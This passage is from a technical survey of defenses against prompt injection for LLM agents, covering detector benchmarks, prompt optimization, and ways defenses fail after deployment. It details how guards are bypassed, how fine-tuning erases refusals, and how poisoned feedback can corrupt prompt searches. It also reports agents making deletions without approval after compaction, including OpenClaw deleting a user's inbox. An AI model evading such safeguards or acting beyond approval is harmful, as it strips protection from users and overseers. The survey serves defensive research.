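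A private test set reduces the risk that a model has already seen the examples. The March 2026 comparison in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* used 159 machine-generated attacks and 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots in Singapore. Some of the harmless prompts were commands for ordinary work that looked like attacks. The LLM judge had a hand-written prompt with instructions to ignore any fictional or academic framing, classify the underlying request, question its first answer and then give a verdict.

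The error rates in this table follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Type | Missed-attack rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Encoder | 84% | 4.8% | 0.23 |
| ProtectAI | Encoder | 60% | 17.3% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Generative guard | 46% | 9.6% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy reader | 26% | 1.9% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Prompted judge | 13% | 3.9% | 0.84 |
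| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted judge | 8% | 4.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted judge | 17% | 1.9% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | Prompted judge | 21% | 0.4% | 0.87 |

The encoders did badly, but gpt-oss-safeguard came fairly close to the judges. It had the same false-positive rate as GPT-5 mini but missed 42 attacks, compared with 27. The same team wrote the judge's prompt and assembled the test set, and the prompt's instruction to accept ordinary workflow commands is well suited to the misleading harmless examples. The trained detectors had no similar adjustment for this setting.

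The comparison also included Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial service, which had an F1 of only 0.12. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and 59 of the 159 attacks. This is much worse than chance, so the service may have been set up incorrectly, or the researchers may have read its verdicts backwards. With the verdicts reversed, it would have detected 100 attacks and raised three false alarms. Because of this possible error, the result is weak evidence about commercial guardrails.

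A judge's prompt may also fail in a new domain. Fomin tested four hand-written prompts for a judge running on Llama 3.1 8B, which caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on the prompt. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it would be useless for protecting the worker's inbox.

### Gains from a prompt search on new topics

A prompt search can produce high scores on the examples it uses without improving much elsewhere. Lumer, Sen and colleagues measured this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026). They used GEPA to improve two system prompts in an agent that writes reports with citations. The score depended on whether the answer was right, the links worked and the sources supported the claims. The search therefore optimized the quality of the work rather than security, and the experiment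 involved no attacker.

The researchers grouped questions by source article so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used 24 questions to generate revisions, 24 to choose the best prompt, and 500 questions on 254 topics for the final test. The chosen prompt raised the average score by 0.202 on the selection questions but by 0.079 on the final test, from 0.702 to 0.781, so the selection result alone would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6. The 95% interval for the gain on the final test was 0.051 to 0.107.

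The winning prompt contained an obvious sign of overfitting. Nearly half of its words were training questions with their answers and sources. To find out whether this material explained the larger gain during selection, Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on three more groups of questions:

- On the exact 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics.
- On new questions about topics whose answers appeared in the prompt, the gain was 0.071.
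- On new questions about the other training topics, the gain was 0.154.

The memorized answers therefore didn't seem to help, even on the questions they came from. The researchers attribute the inflated selection score mainly to luck in picking the top scorer. The change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065.

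Some of the advice the search found carried over to new topics, such as putting the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim. Prompts from two repeat searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on new topics. The memorized material also seemed to add little on these topics. On 100 of the new tasks, the winning prompt gained 0.083 with that material and 0.047 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

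The form of the feedback mattered more. Scores on new topics rose by an average of 0.075 when the reflector received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, but fell by an average of 0.021 when it received only one overall number. Each average comes from just two searches.

The same design would work for a defensive prompt. The defender could test it on the attacks the search used, on new attacks from the same families, and on attacks from families the search didn't use. If the prompt does well only on the attacks the search used, the search probably fitted it to their wording. If it does worse on all three sets than it did during selection, the selection score was probably high by chance.

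### Moving searched text to another model

The GEPA prompt for protecting an assistant's memory worked better on GPT-5.4 than on one of the models used in its search. Research on other tasks also gives mixed results:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models and tried each prompt on the other ten. On a test of logical inference, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% compared with each model's own baseline.
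- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models solved significantly more puzzles with prompts optimized for other models. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.
- *APO-DD* (2026) moved prompts from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B for the task of separating overlapping conversations. Some of them did worse there than the prompt the search had started from.

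Searching for a new prompt after changing models doesn't always help either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Nova 2 Lite and found that the old prompt still worked well. Automatically revised prompts reduced errors on the main test, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but lowered accuracy on a second test.

None of these four studies measured security, where a small loss of accuracy could matter more because attackers can concentrate on the cases that fail. After changing models, an operator should compare the old optimized prompt, the original hand-written prompt and any newly optimized prompt on attacks that were not used to optimize any of them.

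Retraining a defense on a new model can also give a different result. Fomin trained the same kind of probe on several models, leaving InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, out of the training data. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of those injections, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### The closest comparisons of prompts and training

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison, on unfamiliar data, of searched prompts and fine-tuning. Its models receive a text and a guardrail's verdict on it, and predict whether the verdict is correct. This amounts to detecting attacks, because the true label follows from the verdict and whether it is correct. The study held out each of 13 datasets in turn and drew the examples for both methods from the other 12.

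GPT-5.4 received instructions and ten labeled examples. In one version, the researchers wrote the instructions and chose a balanced set of examples. In another, DSPy, a tool for automated prompt search, chose the examples. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out datasets.

| Guardrail being checked | Guardrail alone | GPT-5.4, fixed prompt | GPT-5.4, searched examples | Best fine-tuned model (14B) |
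|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76.1% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 76.2% |

The search changed accuracy by −1.5 to +2.8 points. Letting DSPy rewrite the instructions as well gave slightly worse results than searching for examples alone. The prompted model, GPT-5.4, matched or beat the fine-tuned one in every row. But it is far more capable than the fine-tuned models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the method.

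Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B both as a prompted judge and to supply the internal activations for a trained probe. With about 3.5% false positives for each, the probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections from datasets it had not seen, compared with 46.0% for the best usable judge prompt. In a separate test with a basic judge prompt, each caught about 60% of jailbreaks, and the judge caught more of the plainly harmful requests (85.8% vs. 64.7%). The probe was trained on other injection datasets, while the judge received no examples and all its prompts were hand-written.

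Capable prompted judges have therefore done better than small trained guards against new jailbreaks, and they usually raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. The evidence doesn't show that prompting itself is the reason, and when the two methods were compared on the same model, training did better against injections. If only the agent's model changes, a separate guard or judge remains as accurate on a given text, but an optimized agent prompt has to be retested and a defense trained into the agent's weights has to be retrained.

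None of these studies compares an optimized prompt with fine-tuning on the same model and examples for a tool-using agent. A researcher could do this by using the same labeled attacks and harmless tasks to optimize a prompt for one open-weight model with GEPA and to fine-tune a copy of that model. The researcher could then test both defenses with a new attack family, a new source of documents and a second underlying model, changing one at a time.

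## How each defense is lost after deployment

Every test described so far had the defense in place. In daily use, the defense may be missing or weaker, and the calendar assistant's owner may not notice because the assistant still moves meetings correctly.

A defense can be lost by accident, as when a developer tidies a template and deletes the defensive text. An insider who controls the deployment can also turn it off on purpose, perhaps to stop complaints about blocked mail. An outsider has no such control and has to weaken the defense or get past it. A routine test with planted attacks catches most accidents, but it won't catch an insider who also runs the test, so someone else should keep the attacks and see the results.

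In the table, "reasoning" marks failures inferred from how agents work, with no incident or measurement behind them.

| What happens | Cause | How it shows | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: someone edits the template | Accident or insider | Attacks start working after the edit | Compare the text the model receives with the approved text | Reasoning |
| Prompt: a summary replaces it | Accident | The agent breaks rules late in long sessions | Plant attacks after a summary | Incident, measurements |
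| Prompt: a sub-agent never receives it | Accident | Attacks work only in delegated tasks | Plant attacks in delegated tasks | Reasoning |
| Prompt: the model changes | Accident | Attacks start working after the upgrade | Rerun attacks and harmless tasks before switching | Measurements |
| Prompt: attackers learn its wording | Outsider | Attacks fit the wording | Give the test attacker the prompt | Reasoning |
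| Prompt: attackers corrupt a new search | Outsider | The new prompt is more permissive | Test on attacks that outsiders can't add to | Measurements |
| Guard or judge: a tool's results bypass it | Accident | The log has no verdicts for that tool | Send a known attack through every tool | Reasoning |
| Guard or judge: a call fails and the text passes | Accident or outsider | The log shows errors, but the agent carries on | Disconnect the guard in a test | Reasoning |
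| Guard or judge: an application uses another endpoint | Accident or insider | The model receives texts that have no verdict | Match verdicts to model calls | Reasoning |
| Guard: someone fine-tunes it again | Accident | It misses attacks or returns no clear verdict | Rerun attacks and harmless texts | Measurements |
| Trained weights: someone fine-tunes the agent | Accident or insider | Attacks work although the harness is unchanged | Rerun attacks after every training run | Measurements, for refusals |
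| Trained weights: someone swaps the model | Accident or insider | The log names another model | Record the exact model on every call | Reasoning |
| Trained weights: a holder of open weights trains the defense away | Whoever holds the copy | The developer sees nothing | None on someone else's copy | Measurements, for refusals |

A prompted judge can also lose protection through a template edit or a model upgrade, since its policy is a prompt.

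### When a summary replaces the rules

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, most harnesses have a model summarize the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary, a process called compaction. A rule that appeared only in the original text is lost unless the summary repeats it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the inbox and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue wrote that the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is Yue's own diagnosis, and the lost instruction was a user's request rather than part of a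 system prompt.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to get approval. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

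Where a rule is placed largely determines whether it survives compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result.

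An optimized prompt is safe from compaction if it is in the system prompt and the harness keeps that prompt unchanged. It is at risk if a developer puts it in the first user message. The danger is greatest for rules specific to one business, such as a rule against forwarding a calendar. Chen found that violations of business-specific rules rose from zero to 50%. Models tend to follow rules against plainly harmful acts anyway, and violations of those rose by only 6 percentage points.

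How often an agent breaks rules also depends on which model writes its summaries. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke business rules in 7% of cases after reading its own summary, but in 53% after reading one written by DeepSeek. Shortening the summaries made the problem worse. In Chen's tests, rules survived in 88% of summaries limited to 300 words, but in 23% of those limited to 15 words.

Ordinary performance tests can miss the loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on long tasks, with three rules against cheating in the first user message. On average, about one rule was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. But for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often barely changed task scores. The agents could reread their files to see what they were building, but the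 rules weren't in those files.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries dropped 19% of the users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

A harness can prevent most of this by storing the rules separately and reinserting them after each compaction, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. A forged message claiming to come from the operator overrode the pinned rules in 17% of cases, and in 10% after Chen labeled the rules as coming from the operator.

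Wang and colleagues built a program that finds constraints users mention in passing and stores them outside the summary. It preserved more than 90% of these constraints, while ordinary compaction preserved an average of 17%. An operator protecting an optimized prompt doesn't need such a program, because they already know the text and can use code to copy it back after compaction.

### Sub-agents, upgrades and disclosure

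Some agents delegate work to sub-agents, each with its own input. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes a harness in which sub-agents inherit the parent agent's tools and permissions by default, but the parent must write each one a self-contained prompt. If neither the parent nor the harness includes the defensive text in a sub-agent's input, a sub-agent that inherits permission to send email can do so without that protection.

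A sub-agent may also know too little to recognize an attack. In one setup studied in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the sub-agent sees the delegated instruction but not the original task, so it can't check whether an action serves the user's request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each handoff and checking authorization before every privileged action. These controls limit the damage even if the defensive text is missing.

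A model upgrade can weaken an unchanged prompt, just as the AEGIS detection prompt missed most attacks when Liu and colleagues moved it to a smaller model. A provider may also change a hosted model without renaming it, so the operator needs to rerun the tests on a schedule as well as before planned upgrades.

An attacker who obtains the system prompt can look for cases it doesn't cover. In the closest available measurement, attackers did better against the MELON defense when they knew how it worked, but they usually beat it even without knowing. A defense that depends on secrecy is therefore already weak, though secrecy may slow attackers down.

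### Corrupting a new prompt search

An operator might rerun the prompt search after deployment to learn from recent traffic, some of which comes from attackers. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested what attackers could achieve through that traffic. They used the optimizer TextGrad to revise a chat assistant's system prompt over 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the reviser. They ran the search on 100 harmful requests and measured attack success rate (ASR) on 300 others.

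The table shows the difference between the starting ASR (7–8%) and the highest ASR at any step. "Imitation feedback" means that attackers' requests included text resembling the optimizer's own scores.

| What attackers control | Score the search tries to raise | Change in ASR, points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful requests | Correctness | +18 |
| The score itself | Harmfulness, labeled as helpfulness | +48 |
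| Requests with imitation feedback | Helpfulness | +23 |
| Requests with imitation feedback | Correctness | +48 |
| The same, in 10% of requests | Helpfulness | +10 |
| Requests with imitation feedback, defense on | Helpfulness | +7 |

Harmful requests without tampered feedback did not make the prompt less safe when the search maximized helpfulness, probably because that score also favored safe answers. The same requests did make the prompt less safe when the search maximized correctness.

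The defense marks where each user's request begins and ends, so the optimizer can distinguish fake scores from real ones. It cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without lowering average helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the markers. Also, the highest ASR at any step comes from the worst prompt a search produced, which an operator would not necessarily have deployed.

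This search optimized a chatbot for helpfulness, so the numbers don't apply directly to a search for a defensive prompt. A search scored by code that checks whether attacks succeeded would be harder to manipulate. But GEPA's reflector also reads transcripts that contain attackers' text, and that text could influence its revisions. The operator can guard against this by testing each new prompt on a fixed set of attacks that outside traffic can't change. Reading the new prompt also helps, since the compromised prompts in this experiment contained explicit instructions to minimize refusals.

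### When the guard never sees the text

A guard checks only what the harness sends it. Suppose a developer gives the calendar assistant a tool for reading shared documents, and the harness passes the tool's results to the model without sending them to the guard. The guard is as accurate on email as before, but it offers no protection against an injection in a document.

Guards on actions can have a similar gap. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, a policy that checks individual steps can't detect a violation inside the script. To catch such violations, the environment running the script would have to break it into smaller actions and submit each for checking.

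The harness also needs a rule for what to do when a call to the guard times out. In a hypothetical example, a guard misses 5% of attacks and 2% of calls to it time out. If the harness lets text through after a timeout, 6.9% of attacks get past. If it blocks the text instead, a harmless job with ten tool results has an 18% chance of being interrupted, which tempts operators to let the text through. Retrying once reduces that chance to about 0.4% if timeouts are independent. They may not be, because some texts may cause more timeouts than others, and an attacker can choose what to send.

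A call to the guard also fails when the reply has no clear verdict. A harness that blocks text only when the reply contains the word "unsafe" will let text through whenever the guard answers the user's prompt instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes answered prompts this way in Young's tests.

An application can also reach the model through an endpoint, or address, that bypasses the guard. A developer might use one for a nightly job that summarizes mail, or an insider might use one to avoid delays. Testing the main application won't reveal these calls, so the operator has to compare the model provider's record of calls with the guard's log and investigate every call that has no matching verdict.

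### Three guard models after ordinary fine-tuning

A guard can also get worse while remaining in place. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort its replies into refusals, harmful answers and other replies.

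Each cell shows the percentage of refusals, then the percentage that were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

| Guard model | As released | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85 / 15 | 0 / 100 | 75 / 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 5 / 90 | 15 / 75 | 25 / 65 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35 / 65 | 5 / 90 | 20 / 80 |

Granite Guardian stopped refusing altogether, and WildGuard nearly did. LlamaGuard-3 refused more often than before, but the keyword test is a poor measure of its behavior. The model is supposed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", which probably explains why the test classified 90% of its original replies as neither refusals nor compliance.

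The researchers attribute the damage to changes in how the guards represent text internally. In the original models, harmful and harmless prompts produce distinguishable patterns of activity, and fine-tuning can erase the difference. Their remedy, FW-SSR, adds a penalty for disturbing those patterns. In simplified form, training minimizes

*L* = task loss + λ × average of ‖*F* ⊙ *U*(*h* − *h*₀)‖².

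Here *h* is the guard's internal activity on a safety prompt, and *h*₀ is the original guard's activity on the same prompt. *U* selects 32 directions that help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and *F* emphasizes the directions with the strongest activity. The program raises λ when the task and the penalty would move the weights in opposite directions, and lowers it when they would move them in the same direction.

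The remedy restored most of Granite Guardian's refusals and some of WildGuard's. In a larger test on four sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard-3 used to judge the outputs, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the remedy.

These results are a good reason to retest a guard after any training, but they are weak evidence of how much detection it loses. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and Hossain and colleagues report neither missed-attack nor false-positive rates. Alpaca teaches a model to answer requests, whereas a business adapting a guard would more likely train it on labeled attacks and harmless texts. Several of Granite Guardian's internal measurements fell to exactly zero, so a numerical fault in that training run might explain its collapse.

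More suitable training data doesn't remove the risk. After Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PIShield on delayed injections, more of these attacks succeeded against it.

### Keeping safety through later fine-tuning

The agent's own model can lose its training in the same way. *GradShield* (2026) sorts the remedies by whether they act before, during or after later fine-tuning. The timing determines who can use them. A developer can make a model more robust before releasing it, but a method that acts during fine-tuning helps only if the business doing the training uses it.

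GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced, acts during fine-tuning. It first runs the model on harmful prompts to find which components of the weights matter most for its refusals, and freezes them. It then restricts the remaining changes. Let *X* be the inputs that one layer receives when the model reads those harmful prompts, *W* the layer's frozen weights and *D* the change learned in training. GuardSpace multiplies *D* by a matrix *P* chosen so that *PX* = 0. This gives

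(*W* + *DP*)*X* = *WX*,

so the layer responds to those prompts as it did before, whatever *D* becomes. Protection against other harmful prompts depends on how closely they resemble the ones used to calculate *P*.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems mixed with varying shares of unsafe examples. The table shows what percentage of replies to new malicious prompts a classifier flagged as harmful. The original model's figure was 2.4%. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method with no safety measure, and AsFT is an earlier defense.

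| Unsafe examples in the training data | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

GuardSpace did about as well as AsFT on clean data and better when the data contained unsafe examples, so it could help a business that trains on customer conversations it hasn't fully checked. Nearly all the protection came from *P*. Without it, the harmful share in the 10% test rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. Mathematics accuracy in that test was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% with LoRA. On the newer Gemma-2-9B, however, accuracy with GuardSpace was 70.2%, below the original model's 77.2%.

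Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, act before release. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward. Their method, FRPO, raises the lowest average reward among all models within a certain distance of the one in training, where distance means how differently two models answer. Those neighbors stand in for whatever later fine-tuning might produce. For each prompt, this amounts to maximizing

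−λ log E[e^(−*r*/λ)],

where *r* is the reward for a reply, E is the average over possible replies and a smaller λ puts more weight on bad ones. Suppose one model always earns 0.8 on a harmful request, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training prefers the second model, whose average is 0.9. With λ at 0.2, FRPO scores it at only 0.45 and prefers the first model.

Researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca or mathematics problems. Models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals than those trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and learned the new task about as well. However, FRPO did not always prevent the loss of refusals. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on mathematics and then on writing code. Mathematics accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO and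 to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting.

Neither study measured resistance to prompt injection, so an operator who fine-tunes a model such as Meta-SecAlign can't assume that either method would preserve the model's defense against it.

A weight-trained defense can also be lost without any fine-tuning. A deployment script that loads only the original model leaves out Meta-SecAlign's added weights, and a harness can also omit DefensiveTokens.

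### When the person holding the weights wants the defense gone

GuardSpace can't protect a model from someone who chooses not to use the method. FRPO's protection stays with the released weights, but it covers only models close to the original. Its safety tests also used ordinary training data rather than data chosen to undo refusals. A developer who releases open weights therefore can't rely on either method to stop someone determined to remove the defense. With a hosted model, the vendor can refuse a training job or test the result before making it available.

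The risk that a defense will be removed depends on whom it protects. Resistance to prompt injection protects the agent's owner, who has little reason to remove it except to make the agent more compliant or convenient. Refusals of dangerous requests protect other people, and the person who has the weights may be the one making those requests. A separate guard does not help in that case either, because someone running a private copy of the model can leave the guard out.

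## Cost, review and updating

An operator pays to build a defense, to run it on every task, and to update it as attacks and models change. The running cost also determines much of the cost of building and updating, because a prompt search and the retest after an update are both mostly long series of agent runs.

### One task at current prices

Suppose the calendar assistant makes 20 tool calls to finish a task. Its model runs 21 times, including once for the final answer. The system prompt, tool descriptions and user's request together take up 4,000 tokens, each tool result adds 1,000, and the model writes 200 tokens per run. Every run takes the whole history as input, so the task uses 336,000 input tokens and 4,200 output tokens.

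Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so this task would cost $1.43 without caching. Most of the input repeats text the model has already processed, and caching lets the provider reuse that work. Storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20 per million, so the task would cost $0.29 with caching.

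The memory prompt described earlier was 1,974 characters long, about 500 tokens. A defensive prompt of that length adds 10,500 input tokens over 21 runs. A 50-token reminder after every tool result adds the same number, because each copy stays in the history.

The table is based on some further assumptions. The judge reads a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token tool result, answers in ten tokens without caching, and takes half a second. The guard model runs on a $50-a-month server that handles 10,000 tasks a month.

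| Defense | Added cost per task | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompt, cached | $0.0045 | Negligible |
| Optimized prompt, not cached | $0.042 | Small |
| Prompted judge on Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.004 | 10 seconds |
| Prompted judge on Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.16 | 10 seconds |
| Small guard model | $0.005 | 0.8 seconds |
| Weight-trained defense | $0 | None |

The choice of judge affects cost far more than the choice between a prompt and a guard. If the Opus judge wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would cost $0.28 per task, about as much as the agent. Haiku costs a fortieth as much per token, but the operator would have to check that it catches enough attacks.

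OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic charges a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Caching works only while the beginning of the input stays the same, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of the system prompt would lose most of the savings.

A defense trained into the model's weights adds no tokens or calls. But an operator who has to give up a rented model to use such a defense has to pay to host an open-weight model.

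### Measured delays

Published measurements also show low overhead for prompts and small detectors. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that an agent with a defensive system prompt used essentially as many tokens as one with no defense. In *ToolFence* (2026), an undefended agent averaged 6.3 seconds per case across 200 AgentDojo cases. Prompts and detectors added the least delay, and defenses that called another model to clean or verify text added more.

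In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) trained a 142-million-parameter guard to screen tool results. It takes a median of 39 milliseconds per result on one processor core, or about 0.8 seconds for 20 results, the figure in the table. Guards that reason take much longer. Two versions in *WebAgentGuard* (2026) need 2.15 and 3.24 seconds per check, while the web agents they protect take about 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action. Over 20 checks, these guards would add 43 to 65 seconds unless the harness ran them in parallel with the agent. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found that delay and energy use rise with the number of tokens a defense writes.

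An operator who hosts a judge can get its verdicts in much less than the half second assumed above. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Uber runs on users' messages and its agents' final answers, but not on tool results. The judge writes a single token, and about 93% of its input is a fixed preamble that it can reuse. In load tests on one accelerator, excluding network time, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds.

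Uber's time limit also affected security. In tests before deployment, the chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 15% of generic attacks. A rival approved only 7% but exceeded the limit at 150 milliseconds. However, the chosen model approved slightly more of the harmless requests.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms add up over a long task. If errors are independent, a guard with a 1% false-positive rate interrupts about 18% of tasks with 20 tool results, and one with a 0.1% rate interrupts about 2%.

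If a worker paid $30 an hour needs three minutes to sort out each interruption, each one costs $1.50. The guard with a 1% rate then costs $0.27 per task in lost time, nearly as much as running the agent, while the guard with a 0.1% rate costs $0.03. Running either guard costs another half a cent.

Whether the guard is worth this cost depends on how much damage it prevents. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, a successful attack does $500 of damage, and the guard cuts ASR from 40% to 5%, it prevents an average of $0.175 in damage per task. That would justify the guard with a 0.1% false-positive rate but not the one with a 1% rate.

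Errors are often correlated because the results within a task resemble one another. At one extreme, a guard flags either every result in a task or none, and a 1% false-positive rate interrupts 1% of tasks. At the other, no task gets more than one false alarm, and the same rate interrupts 20%. Clustered errors therefore interrupt fewer tasks, but they can make one kind of task fail every time, even on retries. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change, so an agent using it could never complete that task.

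That example comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which measured how false alarms accumulate. Liu carried out the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attack and no language model, and ran 15 detectors on the 339 results. The table shows some of the detectors at their default thresholds. The last column is an estimate that assumes independent errors and 3.5 results in every task.

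| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Tasks stopped if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most results of the four but stopped fewer tasks than PIGuard or ProtectAI, probably because more of its errors fell in the same tasks. The tasks also vary in length, which accounts for some of the difference between the last two columns.

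A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary documents did not reliably predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. Rates on AgentDojo helped predict rates on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An operator can cheaply measure the false-positive rate on results from their own agent's tools, since this needs no calls to the agent's model.

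However, the test needs many results. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the company StackOne and designed both their guard and its benchmark, saw no false alarms on 110 harmless tool results. That is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, which would interrupt 42% of tasks with 20 tool results if errors were independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless results without a false alarm.

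False alarms can also raise the agent's own bill. *ActGuard* (2026) compared defenses on AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

| Defense | Time per task | Token cost, compared with no defense | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 seconds | – | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 74 seconds | +6% | 35.2% | 48.2% |
| ProtectAI (guard model) | 101 seconds | +46% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
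| Tool filter | 25 seconds | −95% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

A small detector is very unlikely to need 47 seconds per task, so the agent was probably retrying after the guard removed results it needed. The tool filter appears to add little overhead because the agent completed so few tasks.

An operator can run fewer checks by judging only the actions that change something. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a prompted judge that did this added an average of less than one model call per conversation. But it still wrongly blocked 8.2% of harmless cases with one version of its prompt and 4.3% with another.

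### Building a prompt

The search for the memory prompt used up to 732 evaluations in its two stages. If each evaluation were a 20-call task costing $0.29, the search would cost about $210, plus the calls to the model that rewrites the prompt. Running it three times to check whether the result was luck would cost about $630, plus those calls.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, made this kind of search cheaper. GEPA tests every promising revision on the whole selection set before building on it. Their method separates these steps:

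1. It picks up to five prompts from its pool and runs each on 15 training examples.
2. It divides those saved results into small groups, each with at least one failure, and has a model write a revision from each group in parallel.
3. It tests each revision on the three examples that prompted it, and adds it to the pool if it beats its parent there.
4. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, it runs 20 of them on the whole selection set and returns the best.

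With 300 selection examples, that comes to 6,000 scored answers in the last step, compared with 9,000 for a GEPA search that fully tests 30 prompts. Average accuracy over five general benchmarks was still higher than GEPA's, at 45.7% versus 43.0% on Qwen3.5-9B and 22.8% versus 21.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. In those results, a small predictive model chose which prompts to test. Choosing them at random did almost as well and also beat GEPA's average on both models.

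In a separate timing comparison, the new method and GEPA each fully tested 20 prompts. The new method took between half an hour and 6.4 hours per search on A100 chips and was faster than GEPA in eight of ten comparisons. It was also more accurate than fine-tuning with DPO in nine of ten comparisons, but Zhou and Cheng did not give it and DPO equal budgets.

None of these benchmarks involved attacks. In a search for a defensive prompt, each group of three examples would need to include harmless tasks.

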